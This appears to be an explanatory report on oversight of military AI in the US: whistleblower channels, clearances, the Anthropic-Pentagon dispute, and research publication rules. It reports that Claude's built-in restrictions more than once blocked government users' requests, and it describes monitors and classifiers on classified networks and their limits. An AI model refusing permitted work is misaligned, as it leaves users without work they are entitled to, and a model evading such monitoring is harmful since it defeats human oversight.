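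A complaint made through the 1998 route to Congress must raise an "urgent concern". This includes a serious or flagrant problem or deficiency in the operation of an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. The program office might answer that striking targets is a military activity, not an intelligence activity, or that her complaint is a disagreement about policy because a 30% error rate is acceptable when people check every target. Her case would be stronger if she complained that commanders have the wrong number, which is a question of fact. It would be stronger still if the program had given Congress the 5% figure, because false statements to Congress on important facts about an intelligence activity also count as urgent concerns.

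A contractor's engineer has another option if her company lied to get paid. Under the False Claims Act, she can sue it on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the defense company TRW, tried this in a case much like the example. TRW fired her in 1996 after she complained that its missile-defense software could not reliably tell warheads from decoys. The company denied wrongdoing. The government invoked the state secrets privilege and the courts dismissed her suit, so no jury decided whether the software worked.

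### Complaints that reached Congress late

The law sets short deadlines for the first steps of the intelligence route. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible and pass it to the agency's head, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the engineer may go to the committees herself, but she must first give notice and then follow the agency head's directions on protecting the secrets involved. The law sets no deadline for those directions, and no court can review how officials handle the complaint.

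Officials can hold up a whistleblower's complaint, as they did in 2019. That August, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent within 14 days. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, then consulted the White House, whose lawyers said that executive privilege covered much of the complaint. The Justice Department said the complaint was not an urgent concern because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. Maguire sent it to Congress on September 25, about six weeks after the officer filed it and after the White House had released its record of Trump's call with the Ukrainian president.

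Congress responded in 2022 by giving inspectors general the sole authority to decide which complaints are urgent. The change addressed the Justice Department's objection but not executive privilege or delays in issuing directions, both of which caused problems in the next dispute.

In April 2025, another intelligence employee filed a one-page complaint, unrelated to AI, with the same office. According to the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), it alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. On June 6, the inspector general's office told the complainant that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that it could not tell whether they were credible. The complainant asked the same day for directions on how to contact Congress. The office passed on the request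 and followed up at least monthly, without success.

On January 30, 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, approved the complaint's delivery, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. The Gang of Eight could read it from February 2, more than nine months after the first filing, but had to hand it back and could not take notes. When they asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. Two of the eight, both Democrats, called this "unprecedented" in a letter from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). As of February 24, the complainant still had no directions.

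Gabbard's office denied that she was holding up the complaint, PBS reported, and her general counsel pointed out that the law sets no timeline. Gabbard told the inspector general that her former acting counsel had never told her she had to give directions. Christopher Fox, by then the inspector general, called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern.

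The complaint may also have been weak. Newsday reported that Fox's predecessor had found by June 9 that the first allegation did not appear credible, though the complainant did not learn this until February. Fox wrote, according to the same report, that he would probably not have called the matter urgent. But a weak complaint would not excuse the delay, because the law lets employees go to the committees when an inspector general does not find their complaints credible, so that legislators can judge for themselves.

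If the engineer's complaint took as long, Congress might learn of the 30% error rate only after the developers had replaced the model or the war had ended. A refusal like the one over the intelligence report would be even more damaging, because without the logs Congress would have only her word against the program's. The law gives the same freedom to delay to the new director, Jay Clayton, who held the job by October 2026 (Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*).

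A potential whistleblower might also notice how officials treat past whistleblowers. In 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, a statement attacking the 2019 whistleblower complaint as secondhand and the witnesses as biased. The complainant had used the official channel nearly seven years earlier.

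### Losing a clearance

An agency can end the engineer's career without firing her, by suspending her security clearance. She can then no longer read the logs or enter the building where she works, and a contractor with no unclassified work for her may let her go. In 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Judges have been reluctant to review the merits of these decisions ever since.

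Section 3341 forbids agencies to revoke a clearance because someone made a protected disclosure. The engineer normally has 90 days to appeal, but she must do so within the agency. The agency wins if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure, a much easier standard to meet than the one a contractor faces in court. DeVine notes that the engineer can't sue over the result.

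A whistleblower who loses her case can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general, but the inspector general may decline. If the panel is convened, it has 180 days to review her case, and the agency may reject its advice. The Project On Government Oversight objects that national security whistleblowers often have to seek protection from the same agencies they accuse.

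The limited evidence on outcomes is discouraging. In 2018, the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation cases at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other complaints were surely unfounded, and the rules have improved since, but a success rate of about 0.5% would not reassure the engineer. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a more recent campaign of firings and clearance revocations is teaching intelligence staff to stay silent.

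### Telling the public

None of these laws protects the engineer if she gives classified information to the press. She also signed a nondisclosure agreement when she got her clearance, and it binds her for life. Federal law requires such agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights. *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* (Wagner, 2026) reports that an inspector general found the required language missing from the NSA's agreements, and that the Trump administration was considering a standard agreement for the whole government. The omission does not cancel anyone's rights, but an engineer who reads only the agreement could easily conclude that she may not talk even to Congress.

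If she wants to write about the model, she must usually submit the text to the government first for "prepublication review", in which officials remove anything they consider classified. They would certainly remove the 30% figure and might remove any hint that the model has a problem. Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, sued the Pentagon in 2021 over cuts to his memoir and dropped the suit after the Pentagon restored most of the text. An engineer has less influence and probably less money for lawyers. If she skips the review, the government can take her earnings from the text even if it contains no secrets. The Supreme Court allowed this in the 1980 case of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon.

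The most serious risk is the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. For information that is not in a document, prosecutors must also show that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison. The act has no public-interest defense, so a jury would not weigh the lives the engineer's disclosure might save against the harm it might do.

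Hale had worked on drone operations in the Air Force, and in 2014, as a contractor at the NGA, he printed secret documents that were later published as the Drone Papers. He pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act in March 2021, and that July a federal judge in Virginia sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Hale said he had acted out of guilt over the killing of defenseless people. The judge could consider that motive in sentencing him, but it was not a defense to the charge.

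The judge told Hale that he could have spoken out about drone killings without taking any documents. That is partly true, because Hale had already criticized the program in public. But his account was so valuable because of the documents. The engineer could try saying publicly that a certain model is worse than commanders think, but even that might be classified. If she gave no numbers, the program office could deny it.

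The government defends these limits by arguing that one employee rarely knows enough to judge the harm a disclosure would do. The engineer may know that the model fails in cities without knowing that an enemy is deciding that week where to put its launchers. If every employee could release whatever she sincerely thought the public needed, the safety of the secrets would depend on the least careful employee. Officials also worry about disclosures through lawful channels. In February 2026, Gabbard's lawyers warned that the complainant and his or her lawyer could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed secrets while briefing Congress, Newsday reported.

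This is a good reason to keep the engineer from publishing a breakdown of where the model fails, but not to leave her waiting for directions. The intelligence committees may lawfully receive secrets, and a secure room would remove most of the danger. Delay may even make leaks more likely because, as DeVine observes, employees who lack confidence in the official process may go outside it.

### Would the new AI laws help?

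In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with five colleagues from both parties. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

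The bill would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would only have to act in good faith, and that the bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors. It would fit the engineer's problem much better than existing laws do, because a model that mislabels 30% of its targets is plainly a danger to national security, and she would not have to argue that foreign civilians are part of the public.

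But the bill is meant to stop companies from punishing their workers, not to decide who may hear secrets. An engineer at Palantir or Anthropic would still need a recipient with the right clearance and a need to know, and the government could still revoke her clearance. If Congress wants to help people with classified knowledge, it could require agency heads to provide directions within a week and add the armed services committees to the list in section 3234. These short changes would not make any secret public.

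California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would help her even less. It protects safety warnings only if they concern "catastrophic" risks, which Sayidali and colleagues note are those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A strike like the one on Minab exceeds the casualty threshold, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Late amendments also narrowed the group of workers it protects, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It now covers employees of the largest AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at one of those companies who found the field logs while doing other work would not be protected.

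## What can AI companies see on classified networks?

Whistleblower laws help only people who have something to report, and employees of an AI company may know nothing about how the military uses the company's models. In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Claude's role in the Minab school strike. He replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). OpenAI says it can see more. How much a developer sees depends mostly on who runs the servers and what the contract allows.

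### How a model reaches a classified network

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Most customers never receive the file. They send prompts over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can log each prompt, filter it, and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so the military needs its own copy of the model's weights. The developer gives them to the Pentagon or a contractor, who loads them into a cloud that the government has approved for classified data. Amazon and a few other companies run such clouds, in separate data centers with cleared staff. A prompt that quotes a Secret report is also Secret under the rules for derivative classification, and so is the log that records it. No data, including prompts, answers and logs, can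 move to an unclassified network until an approved process has checked it for secrets, so the developer doesn't automatically receive usage data as it would from an ordinary customer.

Updates need approval before they enter a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, gives the fullest public description of this process for Claude. Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude model, so to update it the company has to train a whole new one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the new model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

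### What Anthropic could see

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that once a partner has deployed Claude for military operations, the company cannot access the model, see how anyone uses it, change it, or shut it down. He said the company also cannot run or read any monitoring software, and can influence the model only before deployment. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, quotes the company's declarations at length.

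Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government offered no evidence against the declaration and relied on part of it in its own argument. By August, the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept "backdoor" access. The account is therefore fairly reliable for the arrangements in place in early 2026. It is also unusually detailed, given how little records requests have revealed about Maven. The government filed its entire official record of the decision on the court's public docket.

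Anthropic's cleared employees could not see the military's prompts, even though the company's facilities had a Top Secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

Amodei also told Bloomberg that the use of Claude in the Iran campaign had not broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. He thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web points out that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He could truthfully say that Anthropic's policy allowed Claude to help with targeting if people approved the strikes, but he had no way to know whether anyone had really examined the file on the school.

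### What OpenAI says it kept

On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. It described the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and monitoring around a model) and says its cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop". It said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

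OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses those lines. In a typical safety stack, a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores each prompt and answer and can block a request or flag it for a person to read. On a classified network, that person would need a clearance and permission to read the logs, and could not tell uncleared colleagues what the logs showed.

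This would be a big improvement on Anthropic's position, but it would not show how the military uses the model's answers. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank 40 buildings by military value. The prompt looks the same whether he then spends an hour checking each building or sends the list straight to a missile battery. A request to find patterns in a million phone records may not reveal whose phones they are. To verify that its limits are followed, OpenAI would also need records from the systems around the model, and its announcement does not mention access to those.

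The volume of prompts could also be a problem. If military users send a million prompts a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to review 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or a full day's work for about ten cleared people. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of prompts or reviewers.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need the model on the weapon itself. A drone that has to work without a radio link would need the model on board, but one with a link can take instructions from a distant server. Maven also ranks targets without being installed on any weapon.

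The published contract language is weaker than the three red lines. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". The ban on letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own applies only where law or policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that the ban seldom applies. OpenAI says current laws and policies will continue to apply under the contract even if the government later changes them. Readers can't confirm this from the excerpt because it dates the directive but not the executive order on intelligence that it also cites.

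On March 2, the two sides added language that made the surveillance terms stricter. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new one bars intentional domestic surveillance, including with data the government has bought, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" could still allow analysts to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

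Outsiders can confirm very little of this. OpenAI chose which passages to publish. The contract files that The Intercept obtained, with the oversight section blacked out, confirm that OpenAI's engineers may work alongside the military. The files do not show whether a commander can override the classifiers or how often they block a request. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it might be unable to explain why if the evidence were classified.

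### Google and xAI

Google reached its own classified agreement in late April 2026. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full contract is secret. The reported terms, which come from an anonymous source who spoke to the technology news outlet The Information, let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that, under the contract, the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and their target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control".

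Google's deal with the Pentagon gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requires it to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's control over its safety stack. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

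Google describes the arrangement as access to its commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Google might still be unable to read those requests, because on a classified network both programs may run inside the government's cloud.

Elon Musk's xAI also supplies models for classified use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. No detailed account of the terms of xAI's agreement appears to be public.

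| Company | What it can see | What the Pentagon may do | Basis of public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Nothing after deployment | Most national security work, but no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Sworn declarations and a court ruling |
| OpenAI | Results from its own classifiers, by its account | All lawful purposes, with limits that mostly follow existing law and policy | Excerpts OpenAI published and a redacted release |
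| Google | Not reported | Any lawful government purpose | An anonymous source |
| xAI | Not reported | Not reported in detail | Press reports that a deal exists |

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and the Pentagon had apparently not objected to them. In the fall of 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a new military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, and on February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept it.

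Amodei refused. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human oversight, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with huge amounts of data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic says he knew of no case where the limits had obstructed a military operation.

The Pentagon objected to a private company influencing military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI in a war, but not Anthropic's executives. Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which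 was using the ordinary commercial model.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Anthropic denies ever seeking an approval role in operations.

In a classified program, government lawyers decide what is lawful, often in opinions that the public can't read. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore sets a limit that mainly the customer can check. Anthropic's two limits were more specific, but Anthropic couldn't check whether they were followed either.

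On February 27, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and he formally applied the label on March 3. He also posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon based the label on two laws, which is why there were two lawsuits.

### The two rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term isn't a saboteur. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the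 designation, to say that the two sides were "very close". She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes.

A month later, on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It ruled 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-1049. The 2018 act also covers the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

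Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version of its model through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access a running model. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. In his view, any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later saw the Pentagon's reasons and asked it to reconsider, without success.

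Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list beginning with "sabotage", must mean something subversive and deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor who honestly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

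The two courts read different definitions, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers. But they disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and done at the time, including Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "ideology", while Katsas gave more weight to Hegseth's demand for a contract term, which came before the label. The Pentagon could have had both motives.

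The Washington ruling leaves that label in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are fairly few to base a prediction on.

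### Can a developer enforce rules it can't watch?

To enforce a usage policy, a developer has to learn of violations and respond to them, and Anthropic could do neither on its own. Lin described its policy for the military as a purely contractual limit, with no technology to enforce it. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

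Anthropic could also ask how its model was used, but that proved risky. An Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. From his point of view, a supplier that asks about a secret operation might be preparing to interfere with the next one. But a developer that can't see the logs has few other ways to check whether its customer is following the contract.

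Training a model to refuse certain requests works even when the company cannot see how the model is used, because the refusal is part of the weights. The method is crude, though, because a model can judge only what it is shown. A planner who falsely writes that a person will review every target may get the same help as one who writes it truthfully. The Washington ruling also makes such training legally risky for suppliers, since the majority counted Anthropic's power to shape future versions as part of the danger. By the same reasoning, a secretary in a dispute with OpenAI might call its classifiers a supply chain risk, because they can block requests while the model is running.

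A usage policy has some value even when the developer can't see how its model is used. Many officials follow written terms because they are written, and a whistleblower can point to a clear rule that someone broke. But the developer must rely mostly on the customer to keep its promise to follow the policy.

The Pentagon could improve on this without exposing much by telling a developer each month how many prompts the monitor had scored as high risk in each category, without sharing their text. If the count in one category jumped from five to 500, the developer would know what to ask about, though it could not check the scores. Giving a few of the developer's cleared employees a right to sample the logs, including records of what users did with the answers, would be much better. The public would still have to rely on the developer, which wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

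### Do state incident-reporting laws apply?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law was written for military use or is likely to reveal much about it.

California's SB 53 counts harm from a catastrophic risk as one kind of incident, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The same exclusion limits the law's whistleblower protections. The definition mostly covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A strike that officers approved after Claude summarized a file would probably not count, regardless of how many people it killed. New York's law closely follows California's, so the result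 there would probably be similar.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and this requirement does not depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model on a military network ignored its operators and someone died as a result, its developer might have to report the incident to California. But the state can't authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets, so the report might have to omit most of the facts. The public would not see the report anyway, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymized summaries.

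A developer could also fail to report an incident without breaking the law. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company in Anthropic's position might never discover it.

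## What may researchers publish from defense-funded work?

University researchers don't need help from a developer or the Pentagon to study how AI fails if they use public models and data. The Pentagon pays for a lot of university research, and since 1985 federal policy has let scientists publish most of it. That freedom mostly ends when a project uses military data or tests a system that troops rely on.

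### The 1985 rule

President Reagan set the policy in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from universities. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that a significant amount of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that open university research contributed little to the problem.

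NSDD-189 keeps the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controlling them, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider whether to classify it before awarding the money.

Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial "development, design, production, and product utilization". A study of why image classifiers fail in snow would qualify, but a test of whether Maven's latest detector is ready for use in winter probably would not, even if the same people ran it with the same methods.

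The directive has two gaps. Agencies must periodically review their awards for potential classification, so they can classify a project that began as unclassified. They may also impose any restriction that a statute provides. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned early on that the directive contained a loophole.

The Pentagon has reaffirmed the policy at least twice. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (Aftergood, 2008) links a 2008 memo to concerns about restrictions added after the September 11 attacks. According to FAS, Ashton Carter, then an under secretary, wrote in 2010 that when control is necessary, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism".

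### Contracts and export controls

Pentagon research grants usually leave researchers free to publish, but many contracts do not. The standard clause is in the Pentagon's procurement rules, known as DFARS. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract, or any related program, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
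- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no "covered defense information", a category that includes controlled technical data.

Researchers must ask for approval at least 10 business days before they want to publish. The clause sets no deadline for the answer and does not require the officer to explain a refusal.

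Export controls are a separate obstacle. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial technology with military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export and require a license.

Both sets of rules exclude the results of fundamental research, but a university can lose the exclusion by accepting limits on publication. If a contract lets the sponsor veto papers, the laboratory may need a license before a Chinese doctoral student can work on the project. Under the EAR, a sponsor may review drafts to protect patents or its own trade secrets without ending the exclusion. The EAR exclusion does not cover controlled data that researchers receive at the start of a project.

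A university is safer relying on the wording of the export regulations than on NSDD-189, because the directive makes an exception for statutes. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, said that the directive itself created an exclusion from export controls.

### Following one project

Suppose a professor and three doctoral students, one of them a Chinese citizen, study how an aerial image classifier fails. They begin with public satellite images and an open model, and find that the model often labels city buses as missile launchers. The government normally can't forbid them to publish this, because it has no authority to classify the information.

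Researchers have already published test results based on intelligence-funded data. IARPA, an intelligence research agency, funded Functional Map of the World, a public collection of satellite images whose categories include schools and military facilities. In 2021 a team led by Stanford researchers reported that a standard classifier correctly labeled about 53% of the collection's newer images overall, but only about 32% in Africa, the region where it did worst.

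If a professor wins a Pentagon grant to continue her research, the Pentagon will examine her team's foreign ties before it pays. She can still publish without approval unless the agency classifies the work.

The Air Force then offers 5,000 drone images that are unclassified but controlled. It can lend them on the condition that it approves any paper that uses them. If the professor agrees, she may lose the export exclusion, and the Chinese student may have to leave that part of the project. She could decline the images and keep her freedom to publish, but she would not learn whether the classifier makes the same mistakes on the images the military uses.

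A defense company later hires the team as a subcontractor to test a classifier the company is building. The disclosure clause now applies to the university too. The professor must send her request to publish through the company, which passes it to the contracting officer. The company can delay the request, and the subcontract may also let the company remove its trade secrets from the paper.

The professor could ask the contracting officer to declare her part fundamental research, but the controlled images would rule that out. Her own results may be controlled too. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) includes controlled information that a contractor develops for the contract in its definition of covered defense information. The rules list data sets, studies and analyses as examples of technical information, so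 a table of errors by terrain could qualify.

Finally, the military asks the team to test the version used in Maven. Everyone on the project now needs a clearance, and the program's classification guide probably makes the error rates Secret. The program office can block publication of the paper, and a researcher who published the numbers anyway could be prosecuted.

A team could thus be free to publish the finding that classifiers confuse buses with launchers at the start of the project but have to keep it secret by the end. The disclosure clause does not restrict information that is already public, so a team that publishes its general method and results before accepting military data can keep discussing them afterward, though it may not be free to say that Maven has the same weakness.

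### Controls without classification

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes a policy that generally favors openness, with exceptions for classified research and some export-controlled information. NSDD-189 was meant to make classification the main way to control fundamental research, but under the contract rules, research that involves covered defense information, a type of controlled unclassified information, isn't fundamental. An official can therefore control a project by supplying a controlled data set, without classifying anything.

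Some universities avoid the problem by refusing restricted work. MIT does no classified research on campus, though it runs Lincoln Laboratory elsewhere for that purpose. Such policies protect students, who need publications to start their careers and may not be American citizens. But as a result, many of the professors freest to criticize a military system never see its data. Researchers who do see the data often work at laboratories that depend on Pentagon contracts.

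### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's 2026 guidance still cites NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research. Most of the recent changes concern who researchers work with rather than what they publish.

- **Fiscal 2025 defense act.** Congress barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with organizations on a list of risky foreign institutions, and required periodic checks of research awards, according to the AAU, an association of leading research universities.
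- **September 2025.** A House committee identified about 1,400 papers written with Chinese partners over two years. More than 700 involved organizations tied to China's defense research and industry, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*.
- **January 2026.** The Pentagon ordered annual spot checks of every fundamental research award with security conditions and at least 25% of the others, as AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reported. It also planned a shared database of risk reviews and automated vetting, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.
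- **March 2026.** New guidance from the Department of War (2026) barred funding for fundamental research done with any organization on 13 government lists, or with its equipment. Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* told researchers that the changes were more substantial than in earlier years.
- **July 2026.** The Pentagon kept the disclosure clause when it rewrote its contract rules. It also suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program, which may make it cheaper for universities to handle controlled data but does not help them publish it.
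- **August 2026.** The Department of War ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties by the end of the month or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, reports that the audits had led to more than 80 terminations or similar actions by October. Some were "precautionary" and affected partners not on the list. Universities with a lot of money at stake may well be more cautious than the rules require.

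The March guidance also covers co-authorship. If a researcher has published in the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed organization, the Pentagon requires steps to reduce the risk. Under the guidance, co-authorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal. Still, a professor who wants to expose a flaw in a widely used classifier might drop a well-qualified Chinese co-author to avoid trouble with her next grant.

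There is a reasonable case for these limits, because a foreign military laboratory that works with a team gains skills and unpublished data that it could not get from the finished paper. But this is a much weaker reason to restrict the paper itself.

### What gets published

Under these rules, researchers can publish findings about general weaknesses of AI, but the government usually controls findings about fielded systems. The general findings still help overseers decide what to ask. A congressional aide who has read the 2021 satellite study, for example, knows to ask for Maven's accuracy by region. She can't estimate that accuracy from the study, because Maven uses different models and images, and the Pentagon can truthfully reply that the study didn't test Maven.

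It is hard to judge from the rules how often the Pentagon blocks a paper. The disclosure clause does not require contracting officers to count refusals or report how long researchers wait. Even a complete count of refusals would miss papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal, and papers published only after someone removed the most informative table. The Pentagon could publish the number of requests, refusals and long delays each year without telling an enemy anything useful.

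### Should the government control AI research it did not fund?

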